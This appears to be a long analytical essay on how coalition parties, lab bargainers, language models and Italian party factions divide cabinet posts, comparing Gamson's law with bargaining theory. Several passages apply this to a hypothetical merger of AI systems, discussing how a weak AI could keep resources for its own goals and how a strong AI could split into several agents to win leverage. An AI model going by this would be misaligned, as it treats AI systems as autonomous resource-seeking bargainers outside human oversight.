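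A count of portfolios leaves all of this out. In a dataset like Warwick and Druckman's, Ra'am would appear with 6.6% of the coalition's seats and 0% of its ministries, which looks like a failure to use its position. But its voters may have valued the budgets and the villages more than one or two minor ministries.

### How often small parties lead governments

Kenig (2021), in *A Minority Government?*, compared the governments of 25 parliamentary democracies in April 2021. Eighteen were coalitions led by a party politician, and in 15 of these the prime minister came from the coalition's largest party. The exceptions were Belgium, Iceland and Latvia. Latvia's prime minister belonged to the smallest party in parliament, which had won 8 of 100 seats, and he took office after candidates from larger parties had failed to form a government. Kenig observes that such appointments usually follow a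 deadlock, as Bennett's did in June 2021.

Over a longer period, too, equal voting weight did not give the smallest party an equal chance to lead. Ansolabehere and colleagues examined 36 coalition governments from parliaments where three parties had equal voting weight, so that any two could form a majority. The largest party led 26 of these governments, the second largest led 9 and the smallest led 1.

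Israel may also be a poor guide to other countries, because its prime ministers' parties do unusually well. Rasch and colleagues calculate that from 1948 to 1996 these parties brought an average of 69% of the coalition's seats and received 66% of the posts, a slight loss of the kind found across Western Europe. Since 2003 they have brought 47% and received 54%. Between these periods, Israel made its governments harder to remove by requiring a majority of all members, not just of those voting. Rasch and colleagues argue that when a government is secure, its leading party has less need to give its partners more than their share of posts to keep them in the coalition.

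### Two theories of what a vote is worth

Most bargaining theory starts from voting weight and assumes that a party's partners must offer it something in return for its votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues give an example in which parties A and B have one vote each and party C has two. Anyone who needs two more votes can get them from C or from A and B together. C therefore can't demand more than A and B combined, and competition leads all three to demand the same amount per vote.

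The theories disagree about whether the formateur gets more than its proportional share. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the formateur offers its partners just enough to win a majority and keeps the rest. In Massimo Morelli's 1999 model, parties instead take turns naming the share they want, and a government forms when the demands of a majority can all be met. A party that asks for too much risks being replaced, so every party in the government, including the first to make a demand, gets a share proportional to its voting weight.

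Ansolabehere and colleagues put both predictions into one formula. Write w for a party's voting weight, W for the total in parliament and c for the price of a vote. When W is an odd number, the shares of the cabinet are:

partner's share = c × w/W

formateur's share = 1 − c × (W + 1)/(2W) + c × w/W

The middle term in the second line is the payoff needed to secure a bare majority, and the last term is the part of that payoff the formateur keeps by using its own votes. The value of c is 1 in Baron and Ferejohn's model and 2W/(W + 1) in Morelli's, which is close to 2 in a large parliament.

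Suppose four parties have voting weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, so a majority needs 3. If the party with weight 2 governs with one of the others, Morelli's model gives them 67% and 33% of the cabinet. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the split depends heavily on which party is the formateur, the one that makes the offer. The smaller party gets 60% of the cabinet if it is the formateur and 20% if the larger party is, with the rest going to the larger party.

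The 2021 Knesset had 13 parties, enough for seat counts to roughly substitute for voting weights. Using seat counts, Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts that Yesh Atid, as formateur, would get about 63% of the cabinet, or 17 ministries. Morelli's model predicts seven or eight, and Yesh Atid received seven.

It is also unclear who the formateur was, because Lapid had the president's mandate but Bennett became prime minister first. A researcher who treats the first prime minister's party as the formateur would count Yamina's gain as a formateur's advantage. If the formateur is instead the party with the mandate, it was Lapid's party, which received slightly less than its proportional share and gave up half of the term as prime minister.

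### Evidence for voting weight and a formateur's gain

Ansolabehere and colleagues tested the two models on coalition governments in 14 countries, all but one European, between 1946 and 2001. They began with the 36 governments from parliaments with three equally weighted parties. Morelli's model predicts that the formateur gets 50% of the posts, and Baron and Ferejohn's predicts 67%. Formateurs received 63% on average, or 68% if the prime minister's post is counted as three posts.

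A division by seats could produce the same average, so this is weaker support for Baron and Ferejohn than it looks. In these parliaments the largest party held 44% of the seats on average, the second 39% and the third 12%. If the largest party governed with the second, it would have 53% of the coalition's seats, and if it governed with the third, 79%. A mixture of these coalitions could easily average 63% without any gain to the formateur. In Laver and colleagues' plot of governments from such parliaments, shares of ministries lay close to shares of seats, which suggests that this is what happened.

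For all their governments together, Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated this equation, in which voting weight is a share of the whole parliament's total:

portfolio share = 0.07 + 1.12 × voting weight + 0.15 if the party is the formateur

In an average cabinet of 15 posts, the formateur's gain is about two ministries. The amount a partner receives per vote is close to the 1 that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts, and far from Morelli's 2. But the formateur's gain is only a third of the 0.45 that their model implies.

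Neither model predicts the constant of 0.07, which amounts to about one post for every party in government, however little bargaining power the party has. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that this may be because ministries can't be divided, or because of a norm that every coalition member gets at least one. For a party with very little voting weight, that post could be most of what it receives.

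The formateur's gain depends on how one measures a party's strength. When Ansolabehere and colleagues replaced voting weight with the party's share of all parliamentary seats, the gain fell from 0.15 to 0.07. When they used its share of the coalition's seats, as studies of Gamson's law do, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. They consider voting weight the correct measure because the theory is about votes, and seats an imprecise substitute.

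If parties divide ministries by seats, a large party will often receive more than its voting weight predicts. Formateurs are usually large, so in an equation that contains only voting weight, an effect of size could look like an effect of making the offer. Ansolabehere and colleagues partly answered this by dropping every government that the largest party had formed, and the formateur's gain hardly changed, at 0.14. But most of the remaining formateurs may well have been second-largest parties, which in the three-party parliaments were nearly as big as the largest.

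### Seats and voting weight in the same equation

Warwick and Druckman compared seat share and voting weight more directly by using both, along with formateur status, in a single estimate of portfolio shares. The coefficients were 0.705 for seat share, 0.264 for voting weight and 0.022 for being the formateur.

If two parties have the same voting weight and one has a share of the seats ten percentage points larger, it can expect about seven points more of the portfolios. If their seat shares are equal and one has ten points more of the voting weight, it can expect between two and three points more. Being the formateur adds about two points, which is less than half a ministry in a cabinet of 20.

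Voting weight therefore matters, but it improves predictions only slightly. With seat share alone, Warwick and Druckman's estimates missed a party's actual share by 5.54 percentage points on average. Adding voting weight reduced the error to 5.39 points. One reason is that parties with more seats usually have more voting weight, so in most governments voting weight adds little information. In Ansolabehere and colleagues' data, differences in voting weight account for 78% of the variation in parties' seat shares.

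Warwick and Druckman avoided this overlap by separately examining governments whose parties all had equal voting weight. If parties divided ministries by bargaining power, these governments should have split them evenly, regardless of party size. But they still divided ministries according to seats. Laboratory experiments can extend this test because the experimenter decides how many votes each player has and which majorities each can complete.

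In the 45-45-10 parliament, the small pivotal party has 10 seats. If it governs with one of the large parties, it has 18% of the coalition's seats and half of its voting weight. If voting weight is measured as a share of the coalition's total, a coefficient of 0.264 turns that 32-point difference into about 8 more percentage points of portfolios, or nearly two of the 22 ministries. Dividing the ministries by voting weight alone would give the party seven more than dividing them by seats.

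On average, a small party gets a modest bonus for being pivotal. If a prime minister counts as three ministers, Yamina's gain of 4 to 7 points was no larger than that bonus. Yamina was unusual in getting the prime ministership, which small parties seldom do. This required an even split between two blocs, a rival offer and a majority with no seat to spare. A weak AI whose resources were essential to a merger might likewise win unusually good terms if it had another merger to join, but the European record suggests that it should not expect to.

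### Parties that nobody needs

A party can also hold seats and have no voting weight. In a parliament where four parties have 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats, a majority needs 9, and any two of the three larger parties can reach it. The party with one seat can't turn any losing combination into a winning one, so its voting weight is zero. Ansolabehere and colleagues found parties with as much as 10% of the seats in parliament and no voting weight.

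Even a party with voting weight receives nothing in either model if the formateur finds its majority elsewhere. This happened in 2021 to five Israeli parties, which held 58 of the 120 seats. Likud got no ministries, although it was the largest party and had nearly twice as many seats as Yesh Atid. The Joint List had enough votes to replace Yamina, since each could offer six. It stayed out partly because, unlike Ra'am, it was unwilling to set aside national and civil rights issues.

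Studies of portfolio shares omit parties that stay out of government, and the Israeli case suggests how much this matters. Five groups in the 2021 Knesset each had six votes to offer a government. New Hope received four ministries, Meretz and Yamina three each, and the Religious Zionist Party and the Joint List none. The three that joined the government averaged 3.3 ministries, above their proportional share of 2.7, but the average across all five was 2.

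The same correction applies to the merger weights of 0.15 to 0.17 inferred from Western European cabinets for a weak AI with a tenth of the resources. If the AI had only an even chance of being included, its expected weight would be about 0.08, less than its share of the resources. But exclusion might hurt an AI less than it hurts a party. A party in opposition has no ministries, while an AI outside the merger could still use its own resources for its own goals if the merged system let it keep them.

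## Laboratory bargaining games: votes that differ in number but not in power

Even when real parties have equal voting weight, the larger ones have more members who want posts and more chances to lead coalition talks. In a laboratory, an experimenter can change the number of votes and nothing else. The players are strangers dividing money, so they have no voters to answer to, no party members to satisfy and no history with one another.

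Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, set up a game that closely matches the 45-45-10 parliament. Three players held 45, 45 and 9 votes and had $30 to divide. Any two players made a majority. Each entered a proposal, a computer picked one at random, and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, they started again with the full $30. Sessions had 12 to 18 people, who played ten games in groups that changed every time, and some came back for a second session. Each person took home their winnings from one randomly chosen game, plus $8 for taking part.

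Suppose a player with 45 votes proposes a deal with the player who has 9. Under Gamson's law, the small player gets 9/54 of the money, or $5. Under Baron and Ferejohn's model, it gets $10, or $20 if it makes the proposal. In the second sessions, partners with 9 votes got 42% on average, or about $12.60. Partners with 45 votes, five times as many, got 43%, or about 30 cents more. Votes mattered more in the first sessions, when proposers with 45 votes gave 39% to a partner with 9 votes and 48% to a partner with 45.

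In two-player deals, proposers with 45 votes kept 57% or 58% of the money, well short of the two thirds the model predicts. Partners refused low offers so often that a proposer who asked for two thirds would have earned less on average. People behave similarly in the ultimatum game, where one player offers a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Players' votes depended almost entirely on their own share, and hardly at all on what the proposer kept or whether the third player got anything.

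Proposers also favored the small player as a partner when each player's chance of having its proposal picked was proportional to its votes. In the second sessions under this rule, they included the player with 9 votes 77% of the time and a player with 45 votes 47% of the time. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some deals included everyone.) In theory, the others include the small player more often under this rule, which makes up for how seldom its own proposal is picked. When all three players were equally likely to have their proposals picked, the preference for the small player was too weak to distinguish from chance.

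### When a large player has more people to pay

*Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) reports an experiment in which undergraduates at Ohio State University played by the rules of Morelli's model, taking turns to name the share they wanted. They divided $50, and in the unequal games the three players held 2, 2 and 1 votes. Any two could again form a majority, so Morelli's model predicts an even split between the two partners. Gamson's law predicts that a player with one vote gets a third of the money when their partner has two.

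In one version, players kept everything they won. In another, players with two votes kept only half, as if they had to share the money with a second member of their party. Under that rule, an even split of $50 between a one-vote player and a two-vote player pays them $25 and $12.50, while a proportional split pays each about $16.67. This gives anyone who cares about equal pay a reason to follow Gamson's law.

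The table shows the small player's average share in two-player deals. For the $30 game, it covers only deals that a player with 45 votes proposed.

| Game | Gamson's law | Bargaining model | First sessions | Second sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30; votes of 45, 45 and 9 | 17% | 33% | 39% | 42% |
| $50; votes of 2, 2 and 1; players keep all | 33% | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| $50; votes of 2, 2 and 1; two-vote players keep half | 33% | 50% | 42% | 46% |

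Extra votes brought no advantage when players kept all their winnings. When two-vote players kept only half of theirs, the one-vote player's share fell towards Gamson's prediction, then partly recovered as people gained experience. In the first sessions, 55% of one-vote players in two-player deals got a share closer to Gamson's prediction than to Morelli's. In the second sessions only 27% did, and none did in the last five games.

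Frechette and colleagues mention an experiment by Diermeier and Morton with a different result. Players had at most five rounds to agree and got nothing if they failed. Partners' shares were proportional to their votes or closer to equal than that.

### Finding Gamson's law where votes hardly matter

Fréchette and colleagues then analysed their students' deals in the way political scientists analyse cabinets. They combined the equal-vote games with those in which two-vote players kept half, and left the first mover out of each deal to avoid double counting. For the other members, they estimated this line:

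share of the money = 0.18 + 0.58 × share of the coalition's votes

This line resembles the one Warwick and Druckman found for real cabinets, where small members get a bonus and shares clearly rise with votes. Taken at face value, it supports Gamson's law over Morelli's model, which predicts a share of 0.5 whatever the votes.

Part of the slope comes from deals that include all three players. When each player has one vote, two players who split the money evenly each have half of the coalition's votes and half of the money. Three players who split it evenly each have a third of both. A line through these two points has a slope of 1, as Gamson's law predicts, even though no player had more votes than another. The slope reflects the number of players in the deal, because adding a player reduces each member's share of both the votes and the money.

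In the games where players kept all their winnings, one-vote players did about as well as two-vote players, so the true reward for an extra vote was roughly zero. Yet when Fréchette and colleagues combined these games with the equal-vote games, the regression still gave a slope of 0.31.

Unequal chances to propose can also distort regressions that include only votes. In the $30 game, a player with 45 votes was five times as likely as the player with 9 to have its proposal picked, and proposers kept more than their partners, so the gain from proposing will look like an effect of votes. Frechette and colleagues think this largely explains why such regressions support Gamson's law in their data, and they suspect the same is true of data on real cabinets, where the largest party usually leads the talks.

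The two bargaining theories are also hard to tell apart with regressions. In *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005), groups of five divided $60 under either Baron and Ferejohn's rules or Morelli's. Under Baron and Ferejohn's rules, theory predicts that a proposer will keep $16 more than an even three-way split, but proposers kept only about $4 more. Because people behaved much more alike under the two sets of rules than the theories predict, the usual regressions could not identify which rules a group had followed. In both cases, the estimates looked like those from real cabinets.

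Fréchette and colleagues propose a stricter test that counts a partner's votes only if Gamson's law would have selected that partner, because Gamson also expected the party forming a coalition to choose the partner who would take the smallest share. In the three-player games, this cut the slope from 0.58 to 0.16 and raised the constant to 0.39, much closer to Morelli's prediction. But the test partly penalises Gamson's law for mispredicting the choice of partner, which it often does for real parties too. Anyone interested only in how partners divide a cabinet could reasonably reject the test.

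Martin and Vanberg's log-ratio method avoids the problem with the number of members because it compares parties within the same coalition. Equal partners with equal shares have a ratio of 1 whether there are two of them or five. The method also allows the laboratory results to be compared with those from real cabinets. In the $30 game, a split of 58% to 42% between players with 45 and 9 votes corresponds to a slope of about 0.2, even with the proposer's gain included, compared with 0.71 for Western European cabinets. A proposer's advantage as small as the one in the laboratory couldn't produce the cabinets' slope by itself, so real parties do seem to reward size much more than these students did.

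### Power illusion

Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019), in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, tested the effect of vote counts in a harder game. Five people divided 150 tokens under Baron and Ferejohn's rules. In one version, each had one vote and a proposal needed three. In another, they had 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 votes and a proposal needed 18. The three smallest players together had 18 votes and the two largest had 17, so any three players could pass a proposal and no two could. The players therefore had equal power in both versions, but in the second they had to do some arithmetic to see it. Power illusion is the tendency to mistake such differences in votes for differences in power.

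Each of 200 people played one of these two versions 20 times, with a new group and newly assigned votes each time. In the first ten games, those who voted on someone else's proposal earned roughly 1.6 to 2.5 tokens more for each extra vote they held. A player with 9 votes therefore earned about 6 to 10 tokens more than a player with 5, and the average was around 27 tokens.

In the last ten games the effect reversed, and each extra vote reduced these players' earnings by about 2 to 2.5 tokens. Proposers had begun to pass over the players with the most votes. The chance that a player with 9 votes received an offer fell from 86% to 67%, while players with few votes received more offers than before. Players with many votes were more likely to refuse a reasonable offer, even late in the session, which probably explains why others avoided them.

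The illusion that more votes meant more power faded unevenly. People with many votes kept asking for more when they made the proposal and kept refusing offers that others accepted, but refusing no longer earned them more. A ten-minute break after the tenth game helped people see past the vote counts sooner than groups that played straight through. The emphasis of the research also shifted, from strong evidence for power illusion in a conference draft with the same title (Maaser, Traub and Paetzel, 2017) to its initial effects in the published abstract.

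### Students and party leaders

Inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason European parties divide ministries largely by seats. If proportional division is partly a beginner's habit, bargainers should move away from it as they gain experience, and small pivotal parties should benefit. The students began to move away from it within an hour or two. Party leaders get less practice, since a party may negotiate a coalition only once every few years, but they have advisers, records of earlier talks and much to gain from noticing that a small party is indispensable. European parties have had since 1945 to learn this and still divide ministries largely by seats.

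The version in which two-vote players kept half suggests a better explanation. A party with 90 members of parliament has more people hoping for a ministry than a party with 20, so an even split would leave far more of the larger party's members disappointed. Even a crude imitation of this pressure lowered the small player's share in the experiment.

Many political scientists would object that a game over $50 is weak evidence about control of a government. The stakes are small, and experimenters regroup players at random so that they can't reward or punish one another later. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2016), in *Persistence of Power*, point out that real budget committees bargain repeatedly, and that the power to propose can pass between members from one budget to the next. A party that demands a lot from its partners this year may need them next year. This could make a small party more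 cautious about using its position, but it could just as well restrain a large one, so repetition doesn't clearly favour proportional division.

The order of decisions may matter too. In the $30 game, players chose a partner and a division in the same vote, so a proposer always had another possible partner. Parties in coalition talks often commit to governing together before they settle who gets which ministry, and that commitment makes it harder to threaten to leave. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, study the timing of commitments because theories based on pivotal votes do not match the proportional payoffs in parliaments.

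People may also fall back on an obvious answer when a game is hard to work out, as Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason argued about complicated coalition talks. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) found that more complex games led to more equal splits. Three players divided 240 points, a sum that shrank by 57 if they rejected the first proposal. Because each player had one vote, an equal split was also proportional, so the result is consistent with either equality or proportionality being the obvious answer.

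In a merger of AI systems, a weak AI that is a unitary actor might do better than a small party, because it has no party members waiting for posts and so lacks one source of pressure for proportional shares. But the extra votes in these laboratory games had no use, whereas an AI's resources are useful even if it makes no deal. A strong AI with nine tenths of the resources therefore has a much better disagreement payoff than a weak one with a tenth. The near-even splits among students are thus no reason to expect a weak AI to get half of the merger weight.

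### Language models as bargainers

Experiments with language models are closer to a merger of AI systems, though they are recent and few involve voting. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model represent three groups, each with one vote. One representative chose which of several plans to put to the vote, and every plan gave each group a fixed number of points.

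Ali first ran 12 games with conflicting interests on the model GPT-4.1, twice under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than no deal would have. When all three had to agree, only two passed, and both made everyone better off.

Ali then ran 60 games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in which a deal required unanimity. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first proposed 77, 33 and 71 instead, the second voted no, and all three groups got their no-deal amounts. A deal that benefited everyone passed in only 6 of the 60 games. In a second run of the same games, the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, and such deals passed in 31.

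The veto protected the threatened group from losses every time, but usually brought it no gain. Unlike these proposers, the students in the $30 game asked for about as much as their partners would accept. The comparison is not quite fair, because the students could learn from earlier games, while the models made a single final offer. The models are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may be better at predicting a refusal. Araujo and Uhlig found in *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026) that some language models make very generous offers in the two-player ultimatum game, and that their reasoning about these offers centered on the risk of rejection.

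The closest match to a coalition of unequal parties is a simulation of the 2019 talks in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained a version of one language model on each party's manifesto and had the versions negotiate 22 policy topics. They then traced the clauses of the final agreement back to the parties and scored how well each party's proposals survived. The last column applies Martin and Vanberg's curve for ministries to the same seats.

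| Party | Share of coalition's seats | Share of influence on the text | Share of ministries on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| CD&V | 27% | 32% | 29% |
| Open Vld | 23% | 28% | 26% |

Both smaller parties got a larger share of the influence than of the seats, and the division was more even than the curve for ministries. However, the scoring pushes the result towards equality, because it credits a compromise clause to every party that contributed to it. The agent that drafted the agreement also had figures for each party's voting power, so the result doesn't show how the models would have responded to the seat numbers alone. And the parties were negotiating a text, in which one party's gain need not be another's loss.

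None of these language-model experiments gives the players unequal numbers of votes and measures how they divide a sum. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had agents with different voting weights negotiate shares of a reward, but those agents learned by trial and error and were not language models. Running the game with 45, 45 and 9 votes on current language models would be inexpensive and would show whether they divide the money according to vote counts, as people did in their first sessions, or almost evenly from the start.

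## Factions inside Italian parties: how shares depend on who can block a deal

Unlike a player in a laboratory game, a party leader has to satisfy members who want posts and may rebel if they don't get them. Italy's Christian Democrats, who governed from the end of the Second World War until the 1990s, had an extreme form of this problem. Their factions claimed ministries from the party much as parties claim them from a coalition.

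At the Christian Democrats' 1967 congress in Milan, a group of politicians founded a faction called the Pontieri, or bridge-builders, and won 12% of the vote. Massimiliano Cencelli, a party official in the faction, later explained how it decided what to ask for. He had proposed that factions get party and government posts according to their membership, just as shareholders get posts on a company's board according to their shares. According to *First Republic*, Il Sole 24 Ore's August 2026 obituary of Cencelli, the faction's politicians took posts covering the interior, defence, tourism and the postal service. Journalists named the method the Cencelli manual, although nobody ever published it. Gianfranco Rotondi, a former leader of the Christian Democrats, recalls that the manual gave every position, from minister to committee chair, a score for its power. Warwick and Druckman asked experts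 for similar scores decades later.

### How closely factions' shares followed their size

Factions in Italian parties put rival motions to a vote at the party congress, and the result decides how many seats each faction gets on the party's national council. A faction's share of those seats measures its size, just as parliamentary seats measure the size of a party. *Contending Models of Portfolio Allocation and Office Payoffs to Party Factions* (Mershon 2001) used Christian Democrat data from 1963 to 1979 to compare explanations of how factions divided the party's posts.

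*Intra-party Politics and Party System* (Ceron 2011) reports that, across 145 cases, each one faction in one government, an extra percentage point of council seats brought a faction 0.78 points more of the party's ministers. For junior ministers, the figure was 1.05 across 74 cases, which is almost exactly proportional. The 0.78 for full ministers is very close to the 0.79 that Warwick and Druckman estimated for parties in coalitions.

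Ceron then extended the analysis to nine Italian parties in 49 governments between 1946 and 2010, which gave 331 cases. In about 40% of them, the faction held either none of its party's ministries or all of them. A straight line fits such data badly, so Ceron fitted a curve that stays between 0 and 1. For a faction of average size, with 29% of the council seats, one more percentage point of seats brought another 1.14 percentage points of the party's ministries. In the published version, *Gamson rule not for all*, Ceron (2014) concludes that, overall, factions share posts in proportion to their strength, with some important exceptions.

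One exception is visible in the curve itself. In its simplest form, the equation is

faction's share of ministers = 1 / (1 + e^(3.149 − 6.578 × share of council seats))

The table compares this curve with Warwick and Druckman's line for parties.

| Share of seats | Faction's share of its party's ministers | Party's share of the coalition's ministers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 15% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% |
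| 30% | 24% | 31% |
| 50% | 53% | 47% |
| 60% | 69% | 54% |

Inside these Italian parties, the largest faction tends to gain government posts at the expense of the smaller ones, whereas small parties in a coalition get more posts than their size would predict.

Ministries can't be divided, which probably explains some of this. A coalition has to offer a small party at least one ministry to get it to join, but a party with three ministries can give a small faction none, since the faction already belongs to the party. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ceron's main results held when parties with only one or two ministers were excluded.

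### Threats to leave the party

Ceron argues that a minority faction can get more by threatening to break away, but only if the split would hurt the party and the threat is credible. A split does little harm if the faction is small. The threat isn't credible if the faction agrees with most of the party's policies, because it would lose a lot by leaving.

To test this, Ceron placed the factions on a left-right scale by analysing the words in their congress motions, then measured how far each stood from its party's median faction. The estimates imply that greater distance raised a faction's share of ministries if it held more than about 26% of the council seats, and lowered that share if it held fewer. Large dissident factions apparently received extra ministries to persuade them to stay in the party.

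Ceron also reports that, outside the party leader's own faction, a faction with 10% of the seats gained only 0.4 percentage points of the ministers for each extra percentage point of seats. A faction with 30% gained about one point for each extra point, and more if it was far from the median. The 0.4 figure partly reflects the choice of curve, which is always flattest near 0 and 1, so the effect of distance is better evidence that threats mattered.

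Royce Carroll and Gary Cox had earlier offered a different explanation for proportional shares, based on parties that form an alliance before an election. If the partners agree in advance to divide the ministries in proportion to the seats each wins, they all have a reason to campaign hard. Ceron suggests that factions have a similar reason to raise money and recruit members if their party rewards them by size. This could explain why shares broadly follow size, but not why a faction's distance from the median should help it when it is large and hurt it when it is small.

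### What a leader can take

The party leader's faction received about ten percentage points more of the ministers than its size alone would predict. Ceron compares the leader to the proposer in a bargaining game, who can keep a little extra and still make the other factions an offer that is hard to refuse because it is close to proportional. The advantage grew with the government's majority and was clear only when that majority was safe. When a few defections could bring the government down, leaders had less freedom to favour their own followers.

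Mershon had found that the median Christian Democrat faction also did better than its size predicted. In Ceron's larger dataset, the median faction gained nothing from its position unless the leader belonged to it.

Mershon (2001), in *Party Factions and Coalition Government*, found that proportionality had only a weak influence on how the Christian Democrats divided ministries among their factions once the party congress elected the secretary general directly. Before then, a committee of faction representatives chose the secretary general, who needed their support to keep the job. The switch to direct election affected the division of ministries more than the introduction of proportional representation in the party's internal elections did.

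The effect looks smaller across nine parties. Ceron estimates that when a faction held one more percentage point of seats, its share of ministers rose by 1.03 points, and that direct election of the leader reduced this to 0.89. The leader's faction gained about 11 points under either system, although the estimate without direct election is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Ceron concludes that the more independent leaders used their freedom mainly to keep large dissident factions in the party.

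Japan's Liberal Democratic Party changed in the opposite direction. According to research that Ceron cites, the party's congress chose the leader until the 1980s, and the winning side took most of the ministries. The factions later chose the leader by negotiation, and the division of posts became fairer. Other researchers attribute the change to faction leaders' threats to leave. In both countries, factions got closer to proportional shares when the leader needed their consent.

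### Counting everyone who can block a deal

Cox applies similar reasoning to bargaining between parties. In his model, no one has a built-in advantage, such as making the first offer, and the talks must include every party or faction that could deprive the coalition of its majority.

Suppose two parties with 40 and 20 seats in a 100-seat parliament form a government and have 12 ministries to divide. The government needs 51 seats and has 60, so it can survive losing 9 members, but any group of 10 or more can bring it down by leaving.

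If each party acts as a single unit, two actors have to agree. Neither can govern without the other and neither has an advantage, so they get 6 ministries each, despite the difference in size. If the larger party instead contains two factions of 20 seats each, and either would leave if it disliked the deal, three actors have to agree. Each gets a third of the ministries, so the larger party gets 8 and the smaller party gets 4. Gamson's law predicts the same division, although the actors did not bargain on the basis of seats.

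| Who bargains separately | Ministries for the party with 40 seats | Ministries for the party with 20 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Two united parties | 6 | 6 |
| Two factions of 20 and a united small party | 8 | 4 |
| Two factions of 20 and two factions of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Four factions of 10 and two factions of 10 | 8 | 4 |

The small party loses two ministries when its partner splits into two factions, and regains them if it also splits in two. Seats affect the outcome only because a party with more seats can usually contain more factions large enough to block a deal.

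Israel's 2021 coalition is an extreme example because it had no seat to spare. Under the model, each party would have received ministries in exact proportion to its seats if all 61 members had bargained for themselves. Apart from Ra'am, the parties did divide their posts almost that way, but the same result would follow if party leaders had copied earlier coalitions.

Oddly, a party in this model gains ministries by being divided. The two factions of 20 each get a third of the cabinet, but as one united party they would get only half in total. A party could therefore benefit from exaggerating its internal disagreements. But division also has disadvantages that this calculation leaves out. Ceron cites evidence that less divided parties are more likely to get into government, presumably because they are more reliable partners. Factions can also damage their own party. *Electoral Competition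 and Factional Sabotage* traces the Christian Democrats' collapse in 1994 partly to factions sabotaging one another.

### Between equal and proportional shares

Real parties are seldom completely united, but they don't consist entirely of independent factions either. Cox's general result is that a party's portfolio share is a weighted average of its seat share and an equal share:

portfolio share = a × seat share + b × 1/n

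Here n is the number of parties in the coalition, and a and b add up to 1.

A simple way to derive a formula of this kind is to suppose that each party has a leadership that can block a deal, plus one blocking faction for every m seats. In a coalition with S seats in total, there are then n + S/m blocking groups. A party with s seats contains 1 + s/m of them. If every group gets the same amount, the party's share is

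(1 + s/m) / (n + S/m)

This is the weighted average above, with a equal to (S/m) / (n + S/m) and b equal to n / (n + S/m).

If m is 20 in the example, the larger party has a leadership and two factions, while the smaller has a leadership and one faction. The larger party then gets three fifths of the ministries, which is more than the half it would get as a unitary actor but less than its two-thirds share of the seats. As factions become smaller and more numerous, a approaches 1 and the division becomes proportional. If there are no blocking factions, a is 0 and every party gets the same share.

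### The test on real cabinets

Cox found that the new model performed better than the standard regression, which goes back to Browne and Franklin. The standard regression adds the same constant to every party's share, about 7 percentage points in Warwick and Druckman's version. Cox's equation instead adds b/n, which shrinks as the number of parties grows. The predicted shares therefore sum to 100% for any number of parties, and small parties get their largest bonus in small coalitions, as Browne and Franklin observed in 1973.

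Suppose a is 0.8, close to Warwick and Druckman's slope, so b is 0.2. The next table compares the result with two published estimates, for a party with 10% of the coalition's seats whose partners are all the same size.

| Parties in the coalition | Warwick and Druckman's line | Cox's equation if a is 0.8 | Martin and Vanberg's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
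| 5 | 15% | 12% | 12% |

With these weights, Cox's equation stays close to Martin and Vanberg's curve except for the very smallest parties. The equation is still a straight line for any given number of parties, so in a two-party coalition it would give a party with almost no seats 10% of the ministries, while the curve falls to zero.

Cox's model may also explain why proportionality varies even between governments of the same country, as Martin and Vanberg found. In the model, the parties' shares depend on how many groups inside each party can block a deal, and that number can change when a party splits into factions or a government loses seats. Martin and Vanberg didn't test this explanation.

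### Where members depend on their leaders

Cox's model also predicts that parties will contain more independent groups in candidate-centred electoral systems than in party-centred ones, and that shares of ministries will match shares of seats more closely. In a candidate-centred system, voters choose between candidates of the same party, so a member of parliament can win a seat through personal popularity and has less to fear from defying the leaders. In a party-centred system, voters choose mainly between parties, and leaders can punish a rebel with a worse place on the party's list. Cox found that shares of ministries do match shares of seats more closely under candidate-centred rules.

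Ceron found that Italian parties had more factions when voters could choose between a party's candidates than when the party fixed their order, but the evidence for this effect was fairly weak. There was much clearer evidence that a party's internal policy disagreements increased the number of factions.

Countries rarely change their electoral systems, so most of the contrast between systems must come from comparing different countries. Those countries also differ in their party histories and coalition habits, which could explain part of the result.

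In the model, a small party's share of ministries can depend heavily on how much control leaders have over their members. In the 45-45-10 parliament, a coalition of one large party and the small one has 55 seats, so any five members could bring it down. If both parties are united, each gets 11 of the 22 ministries, as it would if they were divided by voting weight. If the members of both parties instead form independent groups of five, the large party has nine groups and the small party two, and the ministries split 18 to 4, as they would if divided by seats.

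### What unitary actors would get

If no party contained a group that could block a deal, the model would predict equal shares. Two unitary AI systems that both had to agree to a merger would then each get a weight of 0.5, even if one brought nine tenths of the resources. The weaker AI's weight would be far above the 0.15 to 0.17 inferred from European cabinets. A slight preference within the stronger AI would not be protected in this way, because nothing could block the merger on its behalf.

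This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that no bargainer has a built-in advantage. That is reasonable for parties, which get no ministries outside the government, but an AI that refuses to merge may keep its resources. Suppose the strong AI has 90 units, the weak one has 10, and a merger would increase the total to 120. If both systems value each unit equally, the Nash bargaining solution splits only the gain of 20 evenly, so the strong AI gets 100 units and the weak one gets 20. The weak AI's share is 17% of the total rather than half.

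Equal shares would also give a strong AI a reason to split into several agents before the talks, each with its own right to refuse. A weak AI might do the same, and the shares would then depend on how many separate agents each side could persuade the other to recognise.

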